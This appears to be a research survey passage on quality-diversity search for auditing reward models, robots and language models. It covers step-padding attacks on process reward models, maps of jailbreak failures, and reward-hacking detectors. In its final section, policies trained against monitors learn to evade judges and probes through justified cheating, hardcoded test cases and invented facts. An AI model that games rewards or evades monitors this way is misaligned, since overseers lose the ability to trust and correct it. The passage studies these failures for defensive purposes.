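The scores fall sharply when the robot often hits the furniture, so the pictures apparently contain some trace of collisions, such as a chair out of place. The scores hardly change with the amount of hidden dirt, and the highest-scoring robot in the grid hides at least five patches. An ordinary set of test runs might not include such a robot. The behavior that the empty cell represents may still be possible.

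### A real audit, and the limits of coverage

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) audited reward models that score mathematical reasoning one step at a time. They took correct solutions to school math problems and edited them so that the final answer was wrong. They sorted the edits into an archive of 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and kept the edit in each cell that raised the reward most.

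On one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 cases in which padding the solution with plausible checking steps raised the score even though the answer had become wrong. The largest rise was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores were averages over steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r and the edit adds m steps with an average of u, the score changes by

(m / (k + m)) × (u − r)

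Because the score is an average over steps, adding six steps that average 0.95 to four that average 0.6 raises it by 0.21. When Shihab and Afrin used the lowest step score instead, they found only one successful edit. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, although rewriting the worst step can. The low step score was already available, so a better scoring function g was enough here, without a new description φ. A second reward model had the same weakness, but its score rose by at most 0.005.

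Repairing the faults in 96% of an archive's cells can leave more than 4% of the danger, as a simulation by Shihab and Afrin shows. They gave each of 576 cells a known severity, with the worst set to 1, and repaired every cell that a search had visited.

| Cells repaired | Worst severity remaining |
| --- | --- |
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

High coverage limits the average severity, which could be at most about 0.04 at 96% coverage. Limiting the worst case requires knowing how far any possible fault can be from one the auditor has tested. If tested faults have a severity of at most ε, every possible fault is within distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the worst severity is at most ε + L·r. The grid of 25 cells can't guarantee such a limit, because two edits in one cell may differ greatly in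 meaning, and a new kind of edit has no cell.

Retraining the Qwen model on the faults reduced the rate of successful edits from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. Shihab and Afrin attribute the improvement to training on faulty examples, not to the variety in the archive. The case for QD here is therefore that it shows an auditor different kinds of fault. There is little evidence yet that it improves the repair.

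*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models with a fixed list of changes. It found that changes to a response's style exposed more and larger faults than controlled changes to the prompt.

### Failures of robots that work with people

QD has a longer record of finding failures in robots. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) gives the example of a robot arm that might carry pots safely throughout a user study, then drop boiling water in a home where the stove is farther from the sink. The study would miss this failure if every test kitchen had the same layout.

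Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for such cases in simulation. A user steers a robot arm toward a bottle with a joystick, and the robot has to work out which bottle the user wants and help reach it. The descriptors were the distance between the bottles and how far the user's inputs strayed from a straight path. The search divided the range of descriptor values into cells and kept the scenario in each cell in which the robot took longest, with each run limited to ten seconds.

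| Method (10,000 scenarios each) | Cells filled: distance and straying | Cells filled: distance and user's rationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Random scenarios | 48.4% | 22.3% |
| Search for the worst failure only | 38.9% | 24.8% |

A single bad movement makes a simulated user look irrational, so nearly all random scenarios fall at one end of the grid and do badly in the last column.

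Many of the failures were unsurprising because the bottles were close together and the users were erratic. But the robot also failed with almost perfect users when one bottle stood directly behind the other, because it reached the nearer bottle and stopped. Neither descriptor measures whether the bottles are lined up. Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed the problem when failures appeared in cells where they expected success, and they replayed those scenarios. They traced it partly to a cost function that made the robot overconfident about any bottle it was near, and removing the part responsible fixed the two failures they examined. They recommend turning such discoveries into new descriptors, in this case a measure of alignment, and searching again.

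A cell may have no failures only because the search was too weak to find them. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict each scenario's outcome and simulated only the promising ones. On the joystick task, their method found failures when users were almost perfect and objects were far apart, a region where plain MAP-Elites had found none.

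In their other task, a person and a robot arm worked on the same packages. The new method clearly beat MAP-Elites when the descriptors were the distance between objects and the robot's confidence in a wrong guess. Its advantage was not clear when the descriptors were the robot's path length and waiting time, probably because small changes in object positions already produce many path lengths. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of their scenarios on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated user's movements. This shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen.

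### Maps of language-model failures

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) brought archives to safety testing of language models. Its descriptors in the safety tests include the risk category and the style of the test prompt, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses the same two axes and reports higher coverage than every compared method on every model tested. Its risk categories follow an existing safety taxonomy, so a kind of harm that the taxonomy omits has no row in the archive. A language model classifies each prompt's style, and the paper acknowledges that coverage might partly reflect that model's peculiarities.

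In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used different axes: how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. Their grid had 625 cells, and they counted a cell as a failure if the most harmful response found there scored above 0.5.

| Model | Cells filled | Failures among filled cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 370 of 394 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 146 of 227 |
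| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 0 of 452 |

The model with the highest coverage had no failures, so coverage measures how thoroughly the search explored the grid and is a poor indicator of safety. The empty cells for GPT-OSS-20B are not necessarily safe or hard to reach. Another search method filled 63.2% of the same grid, although it found only 73 failures.

The axes also determine which patterns an auditor can find. For GPT-OSS-20B, failures clustered among direct requests with low to moderate claims of authority, and along the edge of the grid where claimed authority was highest. An archive sorted only by risk category would have merged these groups. But Munshi and colleagues scored each response by the worst of ten categories of harm, so their map doesn't show which kind of harm occurred where.

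All of these axes describe the prompt, so two very different harmful answers to similar prompts belong in the same cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by textual similarity instead of using a grid. Nobody has to name the axes in advance, but that similarity then determines which prompts count as different.

### When no known feature explains a correction

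Someone has to choose the second set of descriptors for an audit. A person who corrects a robot may care about something that neither set includes, and the robot can sometimes detect this from the correction.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot knows three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It considers many possible weightings θ of these features and models a person's demonstration x as

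P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of x under θ)

A large β means the person's movements fit the weighting θ closely. With β = 0, every movement is equally likely. If the person cares about the laptop, a weighting that emphasizes the laptop fits well with a large β. But if the person cares about something the robot has no feature for, every weighting fits best with β near zero. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, so they could only identify the most likely weighting, even when none fit the person's movements well.

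For a push during the movement, the robot uses a quicker estimate. It compares the push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of β is proportional to

1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Suppose height is the only feature in the robot's model, and a push of strength 2 is enough to lower the arm by a certain amount. If the person lowers it that far with a push of strength 2.1, the squares of the two strengths differ by 0.41. If the person instead pushes mostly sideways with a strength of 10 and the arm comes down by the same amount, the squares differ by 96, and the estimated β is about 234 times lower. In the second case, the person was probably trying to change something other than height.

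Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from a laptop, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weighting with high confidence. They also asked people to demonstrate keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for this, and its confidence was low for every weighting.

From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion. This is the method's main weakness, and Bobu and colleagues expect it to be worse for more flexible models, which can explain more inputs by accident. A large neural reward model could probably fit almost any small set of comparisons, so low confidence would be a less reliable warning.

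In a second study, 12 people physically corrected the height or angle of a cup while the robot moved. Discounting poorly explained pushes brought the robot's behavior significantly closer to the target when it lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but did not feel that the robot understood the task better, which is reasonable because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

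### Teaching the missing feature

The next step is to ask a person for the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced this approach, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested it more extensively in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, a person starts with the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The feature should decrease throughout, so every pair of positions gives a comparison. A trace of 31 positions, which is about average, gives 465 comparisons.

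A network then learns the feature by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons, with feature values in place of rewards. A second training term makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot adds the feature to its list and returns to the correction it couldn't explain.

Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught a simulated robot arm three features with ten traces each. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained ones and did not differ significantly from those taught by experts (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. When the robot lacked one feature, learning it from these novices produced a more accurate reward than training a neural network directly on expert demonstrations.

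The advantage disappeared when the robot had to build the whole reward from features taught by novices. When experts taught the features, the advantage remained for rewards that combined two or three of them. Bobu and colleagues also told participants which feature to teach, but someone who feels uneasy near a robot may not know which feature is missing. The researchers say that an abstract feature such as comfort could be hard to teach this way. People also won't correct the robot for hiding dirt under the rug if they never look there.

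### What detectors miss in a known run

Even when the relevant behavior is in the record, a detector may not recognize it. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model classified more than 93% of its examples correctly. Most of the models tested are light and inexpensive, so stronger ones may well do better.

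Results varied with the kind of behavior. The four stronger models with results on all six datasets recognized 98% to nearly 100% of cases of tampering with the reward code. They were right on 79% to 92% of cases of passing a check without solving the task, such as by hardcoding the answers. They did worst on manipulation of the surrounding system, such as changing a timeout, where they were right on 54% to 72% of cases, but this category had at most 43 examples. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, did better on system manipulation (79%) than on tampering (58%).

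The four stronger models were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long runs with tools than on the rest. The share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower on these runs. The datasets differ in more than length, so the comparison can't show that length is the cause.

Quan and colleagues then gave detectors different views of the same runs. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first column uses a larger set of examples than the other two.

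| What the detector reads | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Transcript without the policy's reasoning | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| The policy's reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Suspicious excerpts chosen by the detector | Not run | 0.958 | 0.788 |

Detectors that saw only the reasoning performed poorly, perhaps partly because some transcripts contain little of it. Adding the reasoning to the rest of the transcript helped the strongest of these detectors and hurt the smallest. Excerpts worked well if a capable model chose them, but AUROC fell to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

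None of these policies was trained against the detector, but the policy in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments was. There, judges and probes missed different things. The judge read only the answer and tended to miss cheating that came with a justification. With monitoring, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with printed lists of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they explain a small part of its failure.

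The probe read the policy's current internal activity. The policy first learned forms of cheating that the probe had misclassified from the start. Later the policy's activity also shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower suspicion score than it would have in the original model. Running the probe on a frozen copy, as Prasad and colleagues did, prevents the second problem but not the first. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them had much the same effect.

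In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the policy wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged as the policy learned. Wong and colleagues then tried a more capable judge, more sensitive thresholds and easier tasks. Compared with no monitoring, the improved judge reduced invention by 86.2 percentage points and the improved probe by only 9.
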